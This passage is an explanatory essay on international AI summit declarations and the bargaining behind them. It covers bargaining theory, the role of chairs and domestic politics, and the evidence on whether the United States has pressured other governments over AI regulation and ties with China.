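# US pressure on other countries over AI regulation, and how states bargain over AI summit declarations

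## AI summits and the declarations they produce

An AI summit declaration, also called a statement or communiqué, is a text about artificial intelligence that governments endorse at an international meeting and that is not legally binding. Four summits have produced one since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The United States signed at Bletchley and in Seoul under President Joe Biden, refused in Paris three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and signed again in New Delhi. Since 2025, US officials have openly rejected what they call global governance of AI, meaning international rules for the technology or international bodies with a say over it.

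Observers disagree about how US opposition has affected other countries. Some say Washington has pressured governments into softer declarations and laws. Others say it has only argued its case and withheld its own signature, as any state may. Still others say many governments wanted softer declarations anyway.

Company heads, researchers and campaigners attend the summits in large numbers, but governments decide the wording. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) describes the closing session at Bletchley, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris and other leaders met with the chief executives of AI companies and a few civil society groups. Only the states and the European Union endorsed the declaration. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that most international work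 on AI works the same way, with outsiders advising early on and governments then negotiating the commitments and answering for carrying them out.

Much of the negotiating happens in private. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, drafted its AI convention, the states excluded observers from the most sensitive stage. According to Natorski, they did so at the request of the United States, which did not want governments' positions made public. Such secrecy makes it hard to establish afterwards which states softened which parts of a text.

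### Why governments haggle over words that bind nobody

The EU's handling of the Paris statement suggests that officials take these texts seriously. The member states held a formal written vote before the European Commission could endorse the statement for the Union. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the vote opened on 5 February 2025, that officials extended it twice, and that all delegations had approved by the evening of 6 February. The item was labelled "NBI", for non-binding instrument. Italy approved with a reservation that it would decide later whether to join one of the statement's initiatives, a platform for public-interest AI, because it had too few details.

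The wording changed again after that vote. In the Council's draft of 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants declared that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" on the subject in international forums. Neither version shows who asked for the change.

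Negotiators take this care partly because they build each text on the last. Leaders in Seoul began from the Bletchley Declaration, and participants in Paris commended both earlier summits. A phrase that has appeared once is easier to defend the next time, and people notice if it is dropped. Governments also use summits to launch institutions and joint projects. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and governments backed a regular scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

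Signing a declaration can also cause a government trouble at home. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount that Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by demanding binding requirements on the companies that build powerful AI. Such pressure may achieve little, however. Kyle became technology secretary in 2024 in a government that had promised those requirements, but it had not yet delivered them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote the following year.

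### The series so far

Each host chooses a theme, writes the first draft and decides when to end negotiations over the text. The themes have shifted steadily from the dangers of the most advanced systems to the spread and use of AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) traced this shift by counting the references to AI safety in each declaration. The last column below gives the counts.

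| Summit | Host's theme | Endorsers | US | UK | China | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Safety of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | 14 (leaders' text) |
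| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Action; inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the list Canada published | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact; "people, planet and progress" | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Published totals for the same summit often differ because countries can join a declaration after the summit ends. India counted 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers. Two of them are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, though some accounts report 92 countries. For the Paris summit, Natorski reports more than 60 endorsers.

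China's participation in the summits has varied as much as that of the United States. Ritchie and colleagues report that some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China to Bletchley, while Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without it. China attended and signed the Bletchley declaration, signed neither of the Seoul texts, and signed again in Paris.

A smaller group had already formed at Bletchley. The official record of the joint commitment to test advanced models before release, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten company names. It does not list China, although Cuéllar credited all the governments at Bletchley, including China, with the commitment. Those ten countries and the EU were also the only signatories of the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. The low number in Seoul therefore reflects the size of the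 group at the leaders' session and is not evidence that dozens of governments considered the text and refused to sign.

A long list of signatories is not a sign of a strong declaration. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, attributed the broad support in New Delhi to the declaration's content, which consisted of shared resources, playbooks and guiding principles, with no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or legal liability. Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028.

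### What governments declared at Bletchley and Seoul

Critics and defenders of the later texts judge them against these two. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from such models. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged that people might fail to keep the systems in line with human intent. They also affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their safety, including through testing.

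The signatories were much more guarded about what governments themselves should do. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in light of them, while recognising that national approaches might differ. One sentence suggests that these approaches "could include" classifying AI risks "where appropriate", on the basis of "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Each of the quoted phrases is a qualifier, wording that lets a government accept a sentence without being held to it. "Where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times in the declaration. The signatories also endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation, language that would also have fitted the New Delhi declaration. The hedging in these texts therefore predates anything Washington did after January 2025. In November 2023 the Biden administration was, if anything, going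 further than the declaration. Its executive order, which coincided with the summit, required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report training runs and safety tests to the government.

The Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration, an annexed statement on safety science, and a longer ministerial statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. The leaders supported creating and expanding safety institutes and wanted them to form a network. They also listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals. Inclusivity meant giving poorer countries and disadvantaged groups a fair share in AI's benefits and in decisions about it. The agenda had therefore begun to widen well before the Paris summit.

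Ministers described the dangers in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. They accepted a role in identifying thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without mitigation. Their two examples of such capabilities were giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for discussion before the Paris summit.

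The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its paragraph on trust and safety mostly praises Bletchley and Seoul, and the only dangers it calls risks are those to "information integrity". CEPA pointed out that the New Delhi text dropped the words "risk" and "safety". It refers to "secure" and "trusted" AI, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times despite being short. The change in wording is large, but the texts alone do not show who caused it.

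### Three kinds of forum

The effect of a government's refusal to sign depends on the meeting's rules. At the AI summits, the host publishes a text and each government chooses whether to endorse it, so one refusal does not stop others from signing, as happened in Paris. A government can also sign later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, but it cannot change the text.

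The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the G20, which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, adopt texts by consensus, meaning that no participant objects. Any member can therefore block a sentence or the whole communiqué, and the rest must drop the disputed words, find vaguer ones or issue no communiqué.

In the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, governments seek consensus first and can hold a majority vote if they don't reach it. Natorski gives examples of both outcomes. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus have repeatedly opposed other AI resolutions, but a minority that small cannot stop the Assembly from adopting them.

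Under the formal rules, a US refusal matters most in the G7 and G20 and least in the General Assembly. The AI summits are harder to place because the United States cannot veto a summit text, but a host that badly wants its signature may change the wording to get it.

### Pressure, persuasion and holding out

Pressure means using a threat, a conditional offer or exclusion to make another government's choice more or less attractive. For example, US officials would be applying pressure if they told a government that it would lose access to American AI chips unless it removed a sentence from a draft declaration, or if they offered it extra chips for removing the sentence.

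Persuasion relies on argument alone. In Paris, according to CEPA, Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" of technology and warned against cooperating with China. He stated no penalty for ignoring the speech. It may still have carried an implied threat, but establishing that would require evidence of what else US officials said or did.

Holding out means withholding one's own signature or consent until the text changes. The United States held out in Paris and never signed. Governments that hold out against the same text can want different things from it. Britain also refused to sign, and Singh and colleagues report that it objected that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

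Some cases don't fit neatly into these categories. Under a consensus rule, a government that holds out can block the whole text, so one diplomat may complain of pressure where another sees a state using its ordinary rights. Cases in which negotiators adjust a text because they anticipate a state's reaction are even harder to classify. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted AI principles in 2019. A government representative told Natorski in an anonymous interview that the chairman had steered the talks towards a framework the United States could accept. If the chairman feared only that the United States would not sign, he was adjusting to the possibility that it would hold out. It would count as pressure if he had reason to expect some further penalty.

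The charge against Washington also has two parts, which people often conflate. One concerns the wording of declarations, and the other concerns countries' domestic laws and regulations. Proof of a tariff threat over a country's technology law would not establish that anyone had threatened that country over a summit text. Likewise, deleting a paragraph from a declaration leaves every parliament as free to legislate as before. Bletchley shows how loosely declarations and domestic law are connected. Britain and the EU endorsed the same declaration in November 2023, but Sunak had said shortly beforehand that Britain would "not rush to regulate", while the EU passed its binding AI Act within five months.

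## How states bargain over a summit text

After the host of a summit writes a first draft, officials negotiate it for weeks or months before the leaders meet. In the G7 and G20, each leader sends a personal representative, called a sherpa after the Himalayan mountain guides.

### From first draft to final text

The host circulates its draft, collects comments from other capitals and sends out a revised version, usually several times. Sherpas discuss the whole text, while specialists work on the passages about trade, health or technology. Some passages are settled easily, while others stay open almost to the end. Ten days before the G20 summit in Miami, a Russian envoy said the draft was well advanced but trade was still in dispute, according to *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

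Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets. A draft might read, "Developers [shall] [should, where appropriate] test advanced models before release." A delegation can bracket a word it dislikes, propose an alternative beside it or bracket an entire paragraph. The text is ready for adoption once no brackets remain. A delegation may also bracket a phrase it could accept so that it has something to concede later.

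To avoid calling another meeting, a chair can use a silence procedure, in which the chair sends out a text with a deadline and treats it as agreed if nobody objects in time. Objecting, which diplomats call "breaking silence", is a little harder this way because a delegation has to come forward. In June 2020 Britain broke silence on a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, also on behalf of the United States, Australia, Canada, India and New Zealand. The six objected to the phrase "shared vision of a common future", which resembled a slogan of the Chinese leadership. The General Assembly adopted the declaration that September without the phrase.

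The leaders' arrival sets a deadline, and the passages still disputed on the last night tend to be the ones that matter most to at least one delegation. A delegation may then accept one sentence it dislikes in return for the removal of another. The host of an AI summit can also choose between publishing the text with the signatures it has and negotiating further to try to win over a reluctant government. Negotiating further is risky because governments that accepted the earlier wording may object to the new wording.

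Outsiders can rarely follow these steps, but UN climate conferences publish drafts as they go. In Glasgow in November 2021, the British presidency's first draft called on countries to accelerate "the phasing-out of coal and subsidies for fossil fuels". Two days later the call covered only "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide, and "inefficient" subsidies. At the closing session India's environment minister asked for coal power to be phased "down" instead of "out", and the other countries accepted, several under protest. The drafts show when each word changed, but not who asked for the two earlier qualifiers. India was probably not alone in wanting the last change. Alok Sharma, who chaired the conference, said afterwards that both China and India would have to explain themselves.

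### What each state gets without a deal

A negotiator judges a draft against what will happen if the talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the outside option or the disagreement point. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set its value at zero for each of two rational bargainers and asked what agreement they should reach.

Nash set three main conditions for a bargain. The bargainers should not settle for a deal if another would make both better off. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a long list, they should still choose it when other options are removed. Nash proved that the only solution meeting these conditions is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. In his example, Bill and Jack barter books, toys and other small goods. The best exchange gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, for a product of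 60. These numbers do not show that Bill gained more than Jack, because each man's satisfaction is measured on its own scale. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would not change which exchange has the largest product.

An invented example shows how this applies to a summit. Suppose the strength of an AI declaration runs from 0, meaning no text, to 10. Each state has an ideal strength, and its loss is the distance between that ideal and the actual text. The US ideal is 2, a middle state's is 6 and the host's is 8. If the talks fail, the United States loses 2, the middle state 6 and the host 8. Assuming that a state agrees when it is indifferent, the United States will accept any text up to 4, where its loss is again 2. At 4, the host also loses 4, half of what it would lose if the talks failed.

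The host cannot count on getting 4, however. For a text of strength *t* between 2 and 4, the US gain over no deal is 4 − *t* and the host's gain is *t*. The product of the two gains, *t*(4 − *t*), is 4 at a strength of 2, 3 at 3, and zero at 4. Below 2 both gains equal *t*, so the product is also less than 4. Two equally skilled bargainers would settle on the text with the largest product, which is 2, the strength the United States wanted in the first place. The United States does so well because it loses so little if the talks fail. If the middle state joins the talks and its gain is included in the product, the text with the largest product rises to about 2.7. To get 4, the host would have to make a final offer that the United States could only accept or reject.

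### How the decision rule changes the text

When every state must agree, as in the G7 and G20, the text can be no stronger than the least willing state will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in 1980. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, quote his conclusion that collective action "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal limited the law to cases where all significant parties must agree and they consider the measure only on its own merits, without trades on other subjects.

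Many bodies do not formally require everyone to agree. With majority voting and free amendments, the three states in the example would end up at 6, because the middle state would have the host's vote against anything weaker and the United States' vote against anything stronger. Hovi and Sprinz describe a real case from the late 1980s, when European governments stalled over catalytic converters for small cars while they needed unanimity, then reached an ambitious agreement once the rule changed to majority voting. But governments often avoid voting even where they could. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, treaties prescribed unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but states used them in 79%.

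Under opt-in signing, as at the AI summits, the host can publish its ideal text of 8 without the United States. To get the American signature, it has to come down to 4, a loss of 4, which it will accept only if it values the signature more. That is quite possible, because a declaration about advanced AI means less without the country where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

The middle state has no preference between 4 and 8, since its ideal of 6 is equally far from both. A host that weakens its text for Washington may therefore meet little resistance from the governments in between. This part of the example makes the simplifying assumption that a declaration doesn't affect a state that refuses to sign it. In practice, a declaration may influence companies and other governments even in countries that refused it.

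Underdal later narrowed his law to "pivotal" parties, those without whom an agreement cannot go ahead. Size alone does not make a state pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

A consensus body can sometimes go ahead without one of its members. The G20 met in Hamburg in 2017, soon after Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. The leaders' communiqué noted the American decision, and in the same passage the leaders of the other members called the agreement "irreversible". This works only if the dissenting state accepts a text that records its dissent, as the United States did, because it could still veto the whole communiqué.

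According to Hovi and Sprinz, which state has the advantage also depends on what remains in place if talks fail. In the example, failure leaves no text, which favours the state that wants least. If an earlier agreement stays in force instead, the most enthusiastic state has the advantage, because it can veto any attempt to weaken that agreement. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could in principle have blocked sanctions, but once the Council had imposed them, no single member could get them lifted.

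Summit declarations give enthusiasts much less of this protection. Negotiators tend to build on the previous year's communiqué, but no rule requires them to, and if a year's talks fail, there is no text for that year.

### The power of the chair

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knew what the other wanted. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, instead assumes that negotiators conceal the most they would concede, because a delegation that reveals its limit invites the others to push it there. If they all do this, talks can fail even when there is a deal that everyone would prefer to failure.

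Governments deal with the problem by giving powers to a chair, in Tallberg's account. The chair meets delegations one at a time and learns in confidence what each could accept, then writes a single text to replace the competing proposals. The chair also controls the timetable and decides who speaks. A conference is not in session until the chair says it is, according to the United Nations' *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*.

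A chair can use the same advantages to steer the talks towards the deal it likes best when several would satisfy everyone. Tallberg expects this influence to be smaller under consensus, where the chair has to satisfy every state. Likewise, in the example, a host with an ideal of 8 can get at most 4 under consensus. Under majority voting it could get 8 if it controls which text comes to a vote, because the middle state prefers 8 to nothing.

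If the United States chairs a consensus body, it can offer its own ideal of 2 and refuse to reopen the text. The other two governments would accept, since each loses 2 less than it would with no text. The final text is then half as strong as the 4 that an ambitious chair could obtain from the same three governments under the same rule. The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and also controls who attends. Russia's sherpa said in October that Washington had taken proper account of Russian proposals but had cut some of the group's business meetings, according to РИА Новости's *США обеспечили учет предложений России по проектам итоговых документов G20* (2026).

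Tallberg argues that when the post of chair rotates, other governments tolerate some self-interest in a chair because each expects its own turn. He also sets out a rival theory in which chairs hold back because diplomats expect them to be impartial. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, found that negotiators at climate talks let a chair mediate on substance only when they trusted her competence and good faith, which gives some support to the idea that reputation matters. Delegations may stop telling a host their limits if it openly drafts the text to favour itself or one guest.

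### Politics at home

The example treats each government as having one fixed opinion. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiators as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and another with their own parties, ministries and interest groups. He calls the agreements that would win enough support at home a "win-set". States can agree only on a text that falls within all their win-sets.

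A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that he'd like to accept a deal but could never get it approved. Suppose the US administration would accept a text of 4, but its supporters in Congress would revolt at anything above 3. The host then has to settle for 3 or less. If they would revolt at any text, the talks fail even though both governments wanted a deal. During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that a treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

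A similar problem nearly upset the Paris climate agreement in 2015. The final draft stated that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American lawyers had expected "should". A binding duty might have required the Senate's approval, which President Barack Obama had little hope of getting. The French chair treated the word as a drafting error, and an official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections. The chair's control of procedure avoided a debate that could have reopened the text.

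Summit declarations don't go to the Senate, but Putnam's definition of ratification covers any decision process a government needs to endorse an agreement or carry it out. The EU's written vote on the Paris AI statement, with Italy's reservation, would qualify. He also expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and bargain harder over them, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. That matches the example, where the United States loses only 2 if talks fail.

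Putnam's main case gives reason not to take complaints of foreign pressure at face value. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant throughout, but he "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus that he privately favoured and could hardly have got past his finance ministry and the central bank alone. American officials sometimes invited foreign governments to press Washington harder on oil. In Japan, an insider at the finance ministry, which had lost the argument, attributed the result 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to domestic politics, while an official at the trade ministry guessed it was half and half.

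Putnam concluded that neither foreign demands nor domestic supporters would have been enough alone. In each country a faction already wanted what foreigners were asking for, but it was too weak to win without foreign pressure. A technology minister who wants lighter AI rules could use American demands in the same way and tell the public that Washington had left the government no choice.

### Trades and ambiguous words

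Underdal's law stops applying when governments trade across subjects, which negotiators call issue linkage. Suppose the host offers the United States a trade concession that Washington values at 3. The United States would then accept a text as strong as 7. It would lose 5 on the text and gain 3 on trade, for a net loss of 2, the same as if the talks failed. The host gains 3 from moving the text from 4 to 7, so it benefits as long as it loses less than 3 by making the concession.

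Linkage can also change what is possible at home. In Putnam's account, a majority in one country may oppose a policy such as freeing oil prices, though some of them would support it in return for jobs. Their own government may be unable to create those jobs, but a foreign government can do so by stimulating its own economy and buying more imports.

A trade can isolate a reluctant state as well as win it over. Hovi and Sprinz recount that Britain was the least ambitious member when the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power stations in the 1980s. The other governments compensated the countries that had sided with Britain. Britain could still have used its veto, but it gave way because it did not want to stand alone.

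Conditional offers of this kind count as pressure, though diplomats often regard them as normal bargaining. Underdal listed side-payments alongside argument and political pressure as ways to move a reluctant party. Swapping one disputed sentence for another is different, because each delegation offers only its consent to words in the text.

Negotiators who cannot agree or trade concessions can choose wording that each side can interpret in its own way. A well-known example is Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously after the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The English text calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" or "all" before "territories". Israel has read this as allowing it to keep some of the land, while Arab governments have read it as requiring a full withdrawal. The French version, "des territoires occupés", better supports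 the Arab reading, and the dispute over the resolution's meaning has continued ever since.

AI declarations use milder forms of the same ambiguity. "Trusted AI" can mean AI that has passed independent tests or simply AI from a friendly country. Natorski found that international AI texts routinely pair opportunities with risks. A government that wants rules can quote the passage on risks, and one that doesn't can quote the passage on opportunities. This ambiguity makes a text's strength hard to rate, because a vague sentence may conceal a hard-won concession or commit nobody to anything.

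### Adding pressure to the example

Suppose again that the host publishes its text at 8 and the United States declines to sign. The middle state loses 2 if it endorses the text and 6 if it stays out, so it is better off by 4 if it endorses. American officials then tell the middle state that endorsing will bring a penalty worth 5, such as a new tariff or slower deliveries of AI chips. Staying out is now the better choice, although the state's opinion of the text has not changed. A penalty worth 3 would have been too small. An offer worth 5 for staying out would have had the same effect as the threat.

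The host might respond by softening the text. Endorsing a text of 7 is worth 5 to the middle state, just enough to offset the threatened loss. A host that values the middle state's signature at more than 1 would therefore soften the text from 8 to 7. American pressure would then have weakened the declaration, even though Washington had not asked for any changes and never meant to sign.

When the United States only withholds its own endorsement, endorsing a text of strength 8 is still worth 4 to the middle state. The host may weaken the text to win US support, but no state has anything to fear from refusing.

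Washington could also threaten the host. If the host would face a penalty of 5 for publishing any text stronger than 4, it does better to weaken the text to 4 and lose only the stronger wording.

| Situation | Strength of the text | Who endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, with an ambitious chair making the final offer | 4 | All three |
| Consensus, with the United States in the chair | 2 | All three |
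| Opt-in; the US signature is worth less than 4 to the host | 8 | Host and middle state |
| Opt-in; the US signature is worth more than 4 to the host | 4 | All three |
| Opt-in; the United States threatens the middle state with a cost of 5 | 8 | Host alone |
| The same threat, but the host softens the text to keep the middle state | 7 | Host and middle state |
| Opt-in; the United States threatens the host with a cost of 5 | 4 | All three |

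A summit declaration would have the same text and signatories whether its host badly wanted the American signature or feared an American penalty. Nobody could tell which motive the host had by reading the declaration, even by comparing it closely with earlier ones.

### What the numbers leave out

Real texts vary on several scales at once. A declaration can include strong commitments on children's safety and none on testing advanced models. Hovi and Sprinz call a programme more ambitious if it covers more parties or issues, sets stricter rules or gives international bodies more authority, but they concede that a programme can rank higher on one of these measures and lower on another. A government that cares mainly about access to AI could reasonably regard the New Delhi declaration as stronger than the Bletchley Declaration. Coalitions also change from one subject to another, as Tallberg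 notes, so two governments may side with each other on testing but disagree about the role of the UN.

People outside a government also don't know its real limit. The middle state in the example would sign a text of 8, but it might tell the host that it can't go above 6. If the host believes this and values the signature at more than 2, it will come down to 6, and the middle state will get its ideal text by bluffing. The United States has the same incentive to claim that it can't accept anything above 2. A government's public statement that it "could not sign" a draft may therefore be a bargaining position.

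The value of a signature is just as hard to observe. A host may want the US to sign because that would make the declaration more effective, or because voters would see a summit without a US signature as a failure. Either motive can lead the host to weaken the text without any threat from the US.

### What would show pressure

The most direct evidence of US pressure would be a diplomatic cable, meeting minutes or consistent accounts from people on both sides showing that US officials attached a consequence to another government's choice. A public threat would also count if it named the text or law in question, but general hostility to regulation would not be enough.

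Dated drafts that show who proposed each amendment would help test the milder explanation. If the host softened a sentence after the United States objected, and no official mentioned a consequence beyond a missing signature, Washington was holding out for different wording. If another government had already asked for the same change, the American objection may have made no difference. Even the Glasgow drafts, which are unusually complete, do not show who proposed two important qualifiers.

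The behaviour of third countries can also help show whether a threat was made. In the example, holding out gives the middle state no new reason to refuse, while the threat makes it drop out of a text it would otherwise have signed. A possible threat would be worth investigating if a government endorsed a draft and then withdrew although the wording had not changed, or if countries that depended heavily on American chips or trade refused to sign while similar but less dependent countries signed. Neither would prove a threat, because dependent countries may stay close to Washington on their own initiative.

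Actual penalties are a poor guide to whether the US applied pressure. Successful pressure might leave no punishment to find, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and a tariff that follows a disputed vote may have some other cause. Complaints from the government concerned also need checking, as Schmidt's performance in Bonn shows. They are the strongest evidence when they include a specific demand and a specific consequence, and when the officials making them had nothing to gain at home from blaming Washington.

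## The case that Washington has pressured other governments

Accusations of US pressure come from groups with little else in common. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, Qi and Yin (2026) quote the Chinese trade scholar Li Yong, who told their newspaper, the state-run *Global Times*, that the United States was "drawing a digital curtain to split the global market in two". In AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty*, European campaign groups complain of "US coercion" and ask the European Commission to consider retaliating under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law for responding to economic threats from other countries. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped to shape the EU's AI Act worried as early as March 2025 that Brussels might weaken its rules under lobbying from American companies and pressure from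 the Trump administration.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said afterwards that such wide support, "especially from the US, which held out in Paris", showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved", according to the AFP report in Dawn. Kak was inferring whose interests the text served from who signed it, and did not claim that anyone had threatened a government to get it.

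A stronger version of the case starts from other countries' dependence on American chips, AI models and consumers. US officials have told these governments which technology rules Washington dislikes, and have several times specified penalties for keeping such rules or for working with China. A government that receives a polite objection to its AI law therefore has reason to expect a penalty, even if nobody mentions one.

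The evidence that Washington has pressured other governments consists mostly of letters, diplomatic cables and interviews. Some of these show US officials objecting to AI rules, while others concern rules on online platforms and data, or ties with China. Only the objections to AI rules bear directly on whether Washington has pressed governments not to regulate AI. A tariff threat over a social media law or a warning against joining a Chinese organisation does not by itself show pressure against AI regulation.

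### The letter telling countries to choose

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 governments that they could not belong to both an American AI group and a Chinese one. The American group, Pax Silica, is a non-binding initiative that Washington launched in 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models. President Xi Jinping launched the Chinese group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. Governments that joined the Chinese group would lose their place in Pax Silica, according to the Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

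The drafters said that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They urged governments to "choose deliberately", writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They did not name China, but an anonymous US official told Reuters that the aim was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while signing up to China's "competing vision for AI". China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions "will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests", according to a later version of the story on GDN Online.

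No public report confirms that the State Department sent the letter. Reuters saw an undated draft and could not determine when officials planned to send it or whether they would change it first. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Later in August, the news site Al Manassa reported that the letter had not yet gone out. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as "signaling" that countries might not be able to belong to both groups. The leak may still have had some of the letter's intended effect, since all 35 governments could read about the threat in the press while Washington remained free to drop it.

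It is hard to estimate how much a country would lose by being excluded from Pax Silica. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that in June US officials also promised them faster handling of AI-related cargo through Panama, under a scheme called Pax Pass. Only about two dozen countries had joined. The other governments the letter was addressed to had signed a statement of shared aims on AI, so they stood to lose only the chance to join later. A country might worry more about how exclusion would affect its standing as a buyer of American chips, but Reuters reported no threat about chips.

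Kazakhstan had the most immediate reason to worry. *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reported that it was the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica and had also signed the agreement founding the Chinese organisation. No other country was known to have joined both. The letter doesn't explain this, because the 29 founding members signed China's agreement in July, before the draft became public. If American pressure kept other countries from signing, Washington must have applied it earlier.

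If the department did send the letter, it plainly applied pressure, by threatening a specific consequence for another government's choice. But that choice concerned ties with China, not AI regulation. Critics can point to two links with regulation, though both are weak. All 35 governments had just signed a text supporting "pro-innovation regulation", and might wonder whether a strict AI law would also "conflict" with American expectations. According to Qi and Yin, the Chinese organisation's aims include global governance of AI, so a threat against joining it is also a threat against taking part in one kind of global governance. But the drafters were writing about membership of other groups, and the anonymous official objected to China's role and did not mention rules.

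Other US appeals to foreign governments about China carried no reported penalty. On 24 April 2026 the State Department sent a cable telling its posts around the world to warn foreign governments about Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, that it accused of "distillation" (training a model on the answers of someone else's model). Reuters saw the cable, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). In June Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, urged Europe to side with Washington in its "AI war" with China, AFP reported in The News' *EU should side with Washington in ‘AI war’ with China* (2026).

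Washington has also planned rewards. Through the American AI Exports Program, it wants to sell other countries complete packages, from chips and data centres to applications, partly to keep them from "turning to our rivals". But officials were still setting up the programme a year after announcing it, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin think tank GPPi. They had only just finished collecting proposals from industry, so they did not yet have much to offer a government or withhold from it.

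### What US officials asked of Brussels

The best-documented US approach to a foreign authority about AI rules came in April 2025, when the US Mission to the EU, in effect Washington's embassy, wrote to the European Commission about a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Thirteen experts were drafting the code for the Commission to show companies how they could comply with the AI Act on transparency, copyright and severe risks. Signing was voluntary, but companies that did not sign could expect closer scrutiny, and the Act itself allows fines of up to 3% of annual sales for developers of advanced models.

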